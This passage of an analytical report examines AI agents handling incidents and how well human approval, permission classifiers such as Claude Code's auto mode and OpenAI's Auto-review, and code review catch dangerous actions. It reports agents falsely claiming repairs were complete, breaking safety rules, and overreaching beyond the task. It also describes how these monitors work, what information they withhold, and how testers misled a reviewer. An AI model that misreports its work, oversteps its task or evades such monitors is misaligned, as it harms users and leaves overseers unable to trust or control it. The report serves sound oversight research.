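Agents did much worse on kinds of failure that the older tests didn't include. Claude Code correctly diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the reused problems but 28.2% of the new ones, and OpenAI's Codex fell from 57.8% to 15.4%. In one new problem, a disk occasionally failed to return data, but the agents blamed the application's code and none proposed examining the disk. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 13 new problems, and Claude Code's score on them rose to 48.7% when the researchers added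 minor faults as distractions. The models tested are also several months old.

Clark and colleagues found that agents repaired the failure in 22% to 62% of the cases they misdiagnosed, depending on the agent. Sometimes the agent applied the usual remedy for a familiar symptom, and sometimes it tried fixes until one worked. Human engineers do this too, and users benefit even when the repair was lucky. But a recovered service doesn't prove that the agent's diagnosis was right, and the fault may well return if engineers assume it was.

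Diagnosis on its own remains difficult for agents. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests whether agents can identify the components responsible for incidents from saved records. No model reached 50% when the test launched in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol now leads the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, with 56.2%, just ahead of Step 5 Preview with 55.6%. The scoring penalises agents for naming extra causes, but an engineer might accept a few wrong suggestions if the right one was among them, so the test may understate how useful the agents are.

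Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) tested repair more strictly in *Incident-Arena*. They broke three realistic business applications in 20 ways and gave each agent an hour to fix them. An agent passed only if the service stayed healthy for three minutes under continuing traffic, the repair survived a restart or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault, and the agent left protected data and unrelated settings alone. The best configuration, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of the time. An attempt with that model cost about $3 on average, far less than an hour of an engineer's time.

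Most agents found the right repair quickly but often failed to resolve the incident. They took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes, and in 55% of attempts they completed every step of the reference solution, but 41% of those attempts still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent reported that it had finished while the service was still unhealthy, often because of damage left by the original fault. In most of the others, it broke a safety rule, sometimes by changing a setting it had already fixed. Across eight models, the highest reasoning setting raised the pass rate only from 39.2% to 43.8% and more than doubled the cost.

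A control program like Actus could prevent some of these failures. It could block changes outside a permitted list and keep checking the service after the agent had stopped. Such changes occurred in 448 of the 1,948 failures. Google's agents may therefore be safer than the same models would be in Incident-Arena, although Google hasn't published the data that would confirm this.

Real incidents can also overlap. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced about sixty faults in an hour, with around six active at a time, and called on the agents every two minutes. The best agent scored 41.3 out of 100, almost entirely for recognising faults and locating their causes. None of the ten methods repaired more than 2.4% of the faults before the faults ended. A simple rule-based program with no AI model scored 33.5, higher than nearly all the agents. Several agents left users worse off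 than if nobody had intervened.

That result is weak evidence of how agents would perform on an ordinary day. The researchers used cheap models, and each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes before they removed it. Google tries to give its engineers no more than two events per shift, and a person would probably have failed this test as well. The most useful finding may be that, as the faults accumulated, one agent went from about 4 incident reports per call to more than 35 but made few repairs. Anyone supervising it would have had far more to read when they had the least time to read it.

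None of these three repair tests included human engineers, so we can't tell from a score of 64.3% whether the agent is better or worse than the person it might replace. Fu and colleagues cite one test on live databases that did compare humans with automated systems. Human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the problems, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%.

### What operators outside Google report

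Palcuie, one of the engineers who keep Claude running, said in a March 2026 conference talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, that Anthropic had not handed its on-call work to its own models. This is despite Anthropic's unlimited access to those models and its obvious interest in using them for the work. Palcuie pointed out that his team was still hiring. He finds Claude superhuman at gathering evidence but unreliable at working out what the evidence means.

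His example of the first comes from New Year's Eve, when some requests to Claude began to fail. Claude searched the logs and found that the failing requests each contained exactly 22 images and came from about 200 accounts. It then found that these belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 accounts that somebody had registered at nine a minute, and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have reported the failures as an ordinary software bug and investigated no further.

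The second example is a recurring failure. Claude's servers save intermediate results to avoid processing the same text again. When they lose these results, they have to repeat a lot of work, and the graphs show errors and requests rising together. Claude mistakes the extra requests for the cause and recommends adding servers. Palcuie had corrected it six or seven times. He could write the answer into its instructions, but he expected it to make the same kind of mistake with other failures, and he worried that a new engineer would believe Claude.

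Anthropic's *Claude on call*, a later account from a different team, describes Claude as the first responder when the company's systems for testing and releasing code break. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and it wrote the first situation report in every recent incident that had one. Its fixes are most often pull requests, which an engineer reviews, merges and deploys. The article advertises a product and gives no error rate, though it does say Claude's first answer isn't always right. A broken test system is also less urgent than a failure customers can see.

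The same article mentions a second agent, which gradually turns new features on or off for users while watching for problems. The engineer who built it gave it his own permissions. Google forbids this for agents that touch its live systems and requires each one to have a separate identity with only the access its task needs. An agent with its engineer's permissions can do anything he can, and the logs may not show whether he or the agent took an action.

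## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

People catch few dangerous actions when they have to approve a long series of mostly harmless ones. In an experiment that Anthropic describes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers refused a dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while an AI classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. People do much better when they get fewer requests, written in plain language, and have some reason to expect a dangerous one. Doubts about human approval predate AI agents, because many companies have long used committees to approve changes to their live computer systems.

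### Change advisory boards

A change advisory board is a committee, separate from the development team, that must approve changes to live systems. If a bank's developers want to replace the program that processes payments, they describe the change, its risks and how they would undo it, then wait for the board's next meeting. The board is supposed to notice risks that the developers missed.

For the *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019), DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveyed software professionals about how their organisations approved changes and how well they delivered software. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if a board or senior manager had to approve significant changes. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

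DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up work and release it in larger batches. If the service breaks after ten changes go live together, any of them could be the cause, and undoing the release also removes the nine good ones. The survey data supported this link between more approvals, larger, less frequent releases, and more failures. DORA's current guidance adds that approvers who are far removed from a change may not understand its implications.

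The figure of 2.6 is less impressive than it looks, because DORA's measure of performance includes how quickly and how often a team releases software, and waiting for a board slows any team down. The result on failed changes is more informative, but a survey can't show what would have happened without the boards. Companies often add approvals after a run of bad releases, as DORA points out, so a company could have both a board and a high failure rate even if the board was helping. One sentence in DORA's 2019 report, read literally, links heavyweight approval to fewer failures in earlier research. This is probably a mistake, because the report later cites the same research as finding no such benefit.

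DORA still recommends human review of each change, by another member of the team, with automated tests and limits as a second check. For example, a program could block a change that would raise computing costs above a threshold, even if a colleague had approved it. The board would then spend its time coordinating between teams and making business decisions, such as whether to accept more risk for an earlier launch.

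The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) analysed records of over a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. Its summary attributes a quarter of all high-severity incidents to failed changes. Out-Law News, from the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of major changes and 1.5% of emergency changes.

Change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and in some firms the board had rejected none, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). The FCA questioned how effective these boards were. It suggested they might work more as "flight control" than as a check on quality, as Simmons & Simmons report in *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021). Presumably this means the boards kept changes from interfering with each other,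 which is useful but doesn't require anyone to judge whether a change is safe.

The FCA found that emergency changes, which often skip much of the usual review, failed slightly less often than average. This may be because engineers making an emergency change are usually already watching the system closely, but the FCA wasn't sure of the reason. It also found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for over a year had proportionally fewer incidents from changes, so its findings are not evidence against oversight in general.

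### What an approval rate leaves out

A high approval rate doesn't prove that an approval step is useless. If two boards each review 1,000 changes, of which 50 would cause an incident, one board might refuse exactly those 50 while the other refuses 50 at random and catches only two or three of the bad ones. Both would approve 95%, so nobody could tell them apart without knowing which changes they refused and what happened to the rest.

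In the firms with no rejections, the board's vote stopped nothing, but having a board may still do some good. Developers may prepare more carefully because they expect questions, or withdraw a weak proposal before the meeting. A company can probably get careful preparation more cheaply, though.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent, and suggests that many are clicking by reflex. That may well be true, but most prompts are for routine commands, so an attentive user might approve just as many. Researchers could test this directly by showing people a command known to be dangerous and recording whether they approve it.

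### Why users stop reading permission prompts

A permission prompt is an approval gate for a single action. Answering many of them leads to approval fatigue, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything, such as any program written in Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off. Frequent prompts can therefore leave users less protected than rare ones, because users turn them off.

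*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the approval prompt lacked the information needed to judge the action (a few reports involved both). Prompts usually show a command rather than its effect on the user's files. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in the file, which the agent may have just written. Reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't help much unless the user also opened the file.

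Designers may also mistake users' repeated approval for growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may instead come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep working. A product that starts approving actions automatically because the user has approved forty of them may be relying on approvals the user gave without really deciding.

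### How auto mode replaces the person

Claude Code's auto mode replaces the person who approves actions with a permission classifier, an AI model that decides whether a proposed action may run. The agent can read and search files, and edit those in its project folder, without any check, partly because users can review the edits later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier.

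The classifier works in two stages. First it gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, it reasons through the same information step by step and makes the final decision. When Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real actions by its own employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and both stages together blocked 0.4%.

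The full process stops fewer harmless actions, but it also misses more dangerous ones. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick stage alone missed 6.6% of these, and the full process missed 17%. With only 52 cases, the true rate for the full process could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, then for every dangerous action an agent attempts, the quick stage would stop about 85 harmless ones and the full process about four. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions, which seems reasonable given how users respond to interruptions.

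The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the results because they may contain text that an attacker wrote. At the online shop, the classifier would receive the engineer's request to free some space and the command to delete the volume. It would probably block the command, since the deletion is permanent and she never named that volume. But it would have no information about the customers' orders, and if she had written "delete the old test volume", it might well have allowed the command.

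In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history, which the user hadn't mentioned. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

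When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if no user is present. The user therefore resumes approving actions in a session that has already gone badly, possibly after not following it for hours.

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, unless users had already chosen another setting. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. From version 2.1.283, new interactive Claude Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Administrators can still switch it off for their whole organisation.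 Users who never change their settings have therefore moved from being in the loop for each command to, at most, being on the loop.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic justified the new default mainly with the experiment on 1,053 testers. A research company recruited them for what they understood to be a coding study, and they used Claude Code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

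The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to the auto mode classifier, which blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed only 6 that a tester refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

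If either a refusal or a block were enough to stop a command, together they would have stopped 943. Adding the person would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers were especially poor at catching what the classifier missed. They refused 14.6% of the commands that it blocked but only 5.2% of those that it allowed, a difference that is probably not due to chance. Commands that got past the classifier apparently tended to look harmless to people too. This is evidence against the hope that people and classifiers will make different mistakes and so catch each other's.

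The calculation assumes that the testers would have made the same decisions with a classifier working alongside them. But people might read commands properly if they had to judge only a few difficult ones, or read even less if they believed that software had already checked everything.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's performance stayed the same. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, although testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue within a session can't be the main problem, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. Shorter sessions or more breaks would therefore help only a little.

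### Reasons to doubt the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when people use it with fewer interruptions. It reports that, among its business customers, users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. It also chose what to test and publish. Still, a difference between 13.6% and 89% would be hard to produce by choosing a favourable analysis. But Anthropic describes the commands only as clearly dangerous, without listing them, so outsiders can't judge whether they were typical of what agents do by mistake.

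The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, in an environment built for the study, and many may have assumed that nothing there could do any harm. Engineers protecting their own customers' data would know more about the system and would probably be more careful. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch only 41%, less than half the classifier's rate.

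Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had an AI model grade how much harm each involved and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

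Those percentages depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions would be 63 harmful sessions, and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions would be 72, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall. Anthropic hasn't published the share of sessions it flagged in each mode, so we can't rule this out.

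Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises them to approve actions by hand when making high-stakes changes to live systems, so the work of those who follow this advice will have more opportunities for serious accidents. But auto mode sessions probably contain more actions, which should make harm more likely in each session. The model that graded the sessions may also have made mistakes, although there is no particular reason to expect those mistakes to make auto mode look better.

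Anthropic has had outside companies test the classifier against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted harmful actions into records of real coding sessions, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic used some of the results to improve the classifier. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks off, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks without the classifier, and the test provides little evidence of how well the classifier works.

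In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to click. But he notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he would like more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He thinks an attack might still work if a project's instructions tell the agent to download a test tool that secretly steals data. Someone approving commands by hand would also have trouble catching this attack, since the command looks like part of an ordinary test.

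### Tests in which people did better

People caught more than half of the bad requests in two other tests, neither of which Anthropic ran. The tests differ too much to compare fairly, but they give some idea of what helps people catch bad requests.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people with no software background to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks participants had given it, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who reviewed every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond their tasks.

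scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports results from a programmer's browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over more than 40,000 plays, the average player caught 66.3% of the threats.

| Test | People | Bad requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
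| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people with no software background | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev | Players of an online game | About 34% | 66.3% |

Part of the explanation is probably that bad requests were common. Someone who finds a threat in every third prompt has good reason to read the next one, while a Claude Code user may go weeks without seeing any. The players also knew they were looking for threats. Yan's participants had to make only 18 decisions, and their prompts described each action in plain words, including the recipient and the amount of money.

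Alert players instead blocked many harmless commands. Players refused 45% of requests to run a command that clears out old build files, although developers run it all the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. A real engineer that suspicious would get little work done with an agent, and would probably soon stop being suspicious or turn the prompts off.

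Players were worst at catching commands that hid their effects. They approved "npm run analyze" 64.7% of the time. This command runs whatever script the project has stored under that name, and players could see in the game's history log, just above the prompt, that the script sent data to an outside address. They missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands.

Yan also had an AI model review each action first for 44 participants, either allowing it or referring it to the participant. The model referred ten actions, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked only 53.9% of those seven, no better than the people who had judged every action themselves. Blocking all ten automatically would have stopped all seven, but also three actions that the tasks required. When a classifier refers actions to a person, the protection therefore depends on that person's answers. Claude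 Code's auto mode avoids this problem by usually blocking the action and having the agent try something else, but it relies more on the classifier's accuracy.

Not all of those approvals were errors. More than 80% of the participants who had to decide let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have liked the idea. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task hadn't called for it, so overreach could include actions much less harmful than leaking passwords or deleting a database.

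Another 35 participants set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They did worst, blocking 20 percentage points less overreach, after statistical adjustment, than participants who were asked to approve every action. This was mostly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group separately after the original random assignment, so the exact difference is less certain. But the group felt as much in control as everyone else, which suggests that a user's feeling of control is a poor measure of how well a permission system protects them.

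### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI introduced a similar system, called Auto-review, for its Codex coding agent in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands, but can't use the network. It needs permission to do anything outside the sandbox. With Auto-review, a second AI agent gives or refuses that permission in place of the user.

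*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no decision. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests.

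Auto-review approves 99% of what it reviews, an even higher rate than Claude Code's users or the banks' boards. OpenAI therefore also tested it on cases with known answers. It refused 90.3% of artificial examples in which an agent went too far, for instance by weakening security settings or doing something irreversible. Auto-review interrupts users far less often, but OpenAI didn't report how people performed on the same examples, so we don't know whether it catches more of these actions than they would.

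Trębacz and colleagues report that their testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. They also acknowledge that the reviewer never checks what an agent does inside the sandbox, and that an agent hiding its intentions could write a request that looked harmless.

Most of the reduction in risk and effort came from the sandbox, which handled 93% of the actions without review. In its *Auto-review* documentation, OpenAI tells customers to adjust the sandbox if too many ordinary actions need review, rather than teach the reviewer to approve them. Google similarly has a rule that engineers should redesign a service that repeatedly needs their judgment.

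### Plans and interruptions

Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before starting work.

A plan comes at a better moment than a permission prompt, while the user is still thinking about the task. It is also in ordinary language, so she can compare it with what she wanted. A prompt interrupts her later, when she may have moved on to something else, and covers only one technical step. Still, people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design. The 39% figure shows that they read plans, but nobody has tested whether they would notice a dangerous step planted in one. The engineer at the online shop, for example, would have seen nothing wrong with a plan to "remove unused storage".

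Approving a plan also doesn't determine what the agent will do afterwards. Some participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the task called for. One participant refused several requests, then watched the agent try another approach and couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses a related problem, which is that an action can be harmless by itself and still complete something the user has forbidden. Copying a customer list into a shared folder and making that folder public may each be fine, but together they publish the list. A person who judges one prompt at a time could approve both without noticing the combined effect.

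Experienced users approve fewer actions individually and interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, ending when it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.) Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent, not giving up on oversight.

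That is plausible, but the numbers fit other explanations too. Turns may last longer when nobody has to approve each step, which leaves more time for an interruption. Users who stayed for 750 sessions may also have differed from the others at the start.

Most interruptions don't seem to be about safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to correct Claude or give it missing technical information, and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The next three reasons were that the user already had enough help, wanted to do the next step personally, or had changed the requirements. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the study has no separate figure for those.

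### High-stakes changes

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems, even though people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands in its own experiment. This is probably because the experiment measured how people click through prompts in an ordinary session, while the advice is about careful review of a few important actions. In its earlier article, Anthropic says that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who really does check each action.

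Anthropic hasn't published a measurement of how much careful reviewers catch, but the overlap figures show how much they could add. A reviewer who caught half of the 116 commands that the classifier missed would raise total detection from 89% to 94.5%. The testers caught 5% of those commands by ordinary clicking, so a careful reviewer would have to catch about ten times as many, and these are the commands that are hardest to recognise.

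Some users already divide the work like this, judging by *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about satisfied customers. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. Kai Zhou, who works at the self-driving technology company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his own code, but when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf, he reads the review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve emails or Slack messages to other people.

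Reviewing only irreversible actions would greatly reduce the number of prompts. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its public programming interface appeared to be irreversible. A person who approved just those would get 8 requests per 1,000 actions, few enough to investigate each one. It is also easier to tell whether an action can be undone than whether it is a mistake. For example, someone can know that deleting a volume is permanent without knowing what is on it. But this still requires accurate information about the system, because the same deletion may be reversible through one interface and immediate through another, as it was at Railway.

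## Who reviews the code when AI writes most of it?

At a software company where AI now writes about 90% of code changes, the share that a human colleague reviews has fallen from 89% to 68%, while an AI reviewer checks 84%. Colleagues do more reviewing than they used to, but the amount of code has grown much faster.

Code review is an approval gate for finished work. A programmer or her agent writes a change, and she submits it as a pull request, a proposal that shows every line the change adds or removes. The change becomes part of the shared code only after a colleague has read it, asked questions, requested any corrections and approved it. The reviewer has more time and context than someone answering permission prompts, because no agent is waiting for him and he can see the whole change at once.

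Code review is meant to do more than find defects. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) also lists passing on knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes and sharing ownership of the code. After a good review, at least two people understand the change, so somebody can repair it if the author is asleep or has left the company. At the online shop, a colleague who had reviewed the move of the database in the spring might have recognised the volume's name and refused the deletion. An AI reviewer can find defects, but no second person learns how the change works. If an agent wrote the code and the programmer barely read it, a human reviewer may be the first person to understand it.

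Organisations disagree about whether people should still review code. According to Newman and colleagues, the software company StrongDM tells its agents that humans must not review code, while guidelines from Debian, a free operating system, require human review of every pull request.

### An order to double output

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a medium-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each of them merged per month within a year. The company did not limit their spending on AI coding tools. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

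The developers reached the target, but only in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably accounts for only part of that increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with others in the same month, they estimated that AI had raised output by a factor of about 1.5. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers didn't simply split their work into smaller pieces.

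The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, because the company also had more active developers. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. Human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without a comment stayed at around 50%. AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, overtaking human review soon after the order.

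Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took more than about 63 hours from first edit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays fell in 2026, but only because more pull requests received no human comment.

### More reviews, less coverage

Percentages alone could give the impression that reviewers had started doing less. Converting them to counts shows what happened to the amount of work. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026:

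| What people did with the pull request | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| Total | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

People therefore commented on far more pull requests than before, but on a much smaller share of the total. The number of changes that no colleague looked at grew the most.

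These counts are approximate because the starting dates may not match. He and colleagues measure volume against January to April 2025 but don't date the starting shares. They also report that the share of merged pull requests with comments peaked at about 48% before the order. From that starting point, the number with a comment would have grown by only about a third. The ninefold figure is even more sensitive to the starting share because that share is so small. If 15% of pull requests had gone without human review in early 2025, the increase would be less than sevenfold. The 1.7-fold growth in pull requests with a comment does fit the study's finding that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. With 1.5 times as many reviewers, that would give roughly 1.5 times as many commented reviews.

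Each reviewer seems to have read a fairly fixed amount of code carefully and approved the rest. But an approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code. A small, correct change may need no comment, and an AI reviewer may already have raised the same points. Some of the 99 pull requests without human review were still checked. Their authors may have read them, and AI reviewed 84% of all pull requests, so at most 16% had no review of any kind.

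Whether the company lost anything depends on what the reviews were for. If a hurried colleague was approving changes without reading them, an AI reviewer that reads every line could well find more defects, as Anthropic's classifier caught more dangerous commands than people did. He et al. didn't measure how many defects either kind of reviewer found. Shared understanding is harder to replace, because each of the 99 changes may have been understood by only one person, or by no one.

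### What the revert rate misses

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, which they measured mainly by reverts, pull requests that undo earlier ones. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly overall, and it did not rise among developers after they adopted AI. This is somewhat reassuring because a company that merged much more faulty code would probably have to undo more of it.

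But even if the same share of changes fails, more changes mean more failures. Each developer's reverts rose about 1.4 times with heavy AI use, while their pull requests rose 1.8 times. Customers notice how often the service breaks, so a lower failure rate per change won't help them if the number of changes grows enough to offset it.

Reverts also include only the mistakes that somebody noticed, traced to a particular change and decided to undo. They leave out undiscovered security holes and code that works today but that no one will be able to modify next year. Engineers can also fix a mistake with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and they have more reason to do so when dozens of other changes have gone in since. The revert rate could therefore fall while the number of defects rises.

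The number of bug fixes suggests the opposite of the revert rate. With heavy AI use, bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. The researchers had no access to the company's list of known bugs, so they couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were more likely to submit a bug fix, but the likelihood of submitting a new feature rose by about the same amount, which suggests that these developers were just busier. This comparison would have missed fixes by a different developer and defects that took a month to appear.

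None of these measures includes outages. The company also had generous AI budgets, many new code repositories and a public target that rewarded merging, so review may have declined faster there than it would elsewhere.

### Open-source projects

Review has declined less in public code, and the decline depends heavily on who submits the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the period from October 2025 to June 2026.

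People reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, roughly the same as in 2024. For pull requests with signs of AI use, the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, however many pull requests they submit, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it. People seem to review the ordinary programmer's AI-written code about as often as other code.

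The most prolific accounts get much less review. Bodkin and colleagues counted 42 "fleet operators", accounts with at least 300 pull requests merged in a single quarter. The share of these accounts' changes that people reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to a low of under 30%. Among repositories that were active throughout, it fell only to about 40%, so part of the drop comes from newer projects. Some of these accounts may also submit routine updates that need little review, because the researchers identified them by volume, not AI use.

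By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the others. Over the same period, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. If reviewers had written about as many comments as before, the comment rate would have fallen by roughly this much. This resembles what He and colleagues found at the company they studied, where the number of reviews with comments per reviewer stayed level while the amount of code grew.

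Fewer comments per line could also mean that AI writes longer code for the same job, or that it makes fewer of the small mistakes reviewers used to point out. The comparison between AI and human code is also imprecise. Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI use in only 17% of pull requests by the end, which they call a minimum, so many of the "human" ones were probably written with AI too. They present the data to support their proposal for comprehension audits, in which engineers would have to explain their work to an independent examiner, but they also report the results that weaken their case.

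*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) also studied GitHub and found that human review of agents' code had become more common. The share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% by early 2026, about the same as for human-written ones. Programmers may have been careless with the first agents and then learned to check them.

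The answer depends on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues report that in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent for it. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if she counts as the author checking her own work. She may be well placed to catch the agent's mistakes, since she knows what she wanted, but her review won't catch a mistake in her request, and it leaves only one person who understands the result.

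### What reviewers say about the work

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 others there in July and August 2026. Those who had reviewed code professionally before AI-assisted programming compared their work then and now:

| Since AI-assisted programming began | More often, or agree | Less often, or disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests are too large | 60% | 13% |
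| The author can't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| I review less thoroughly than I want to | 47% | 19% |
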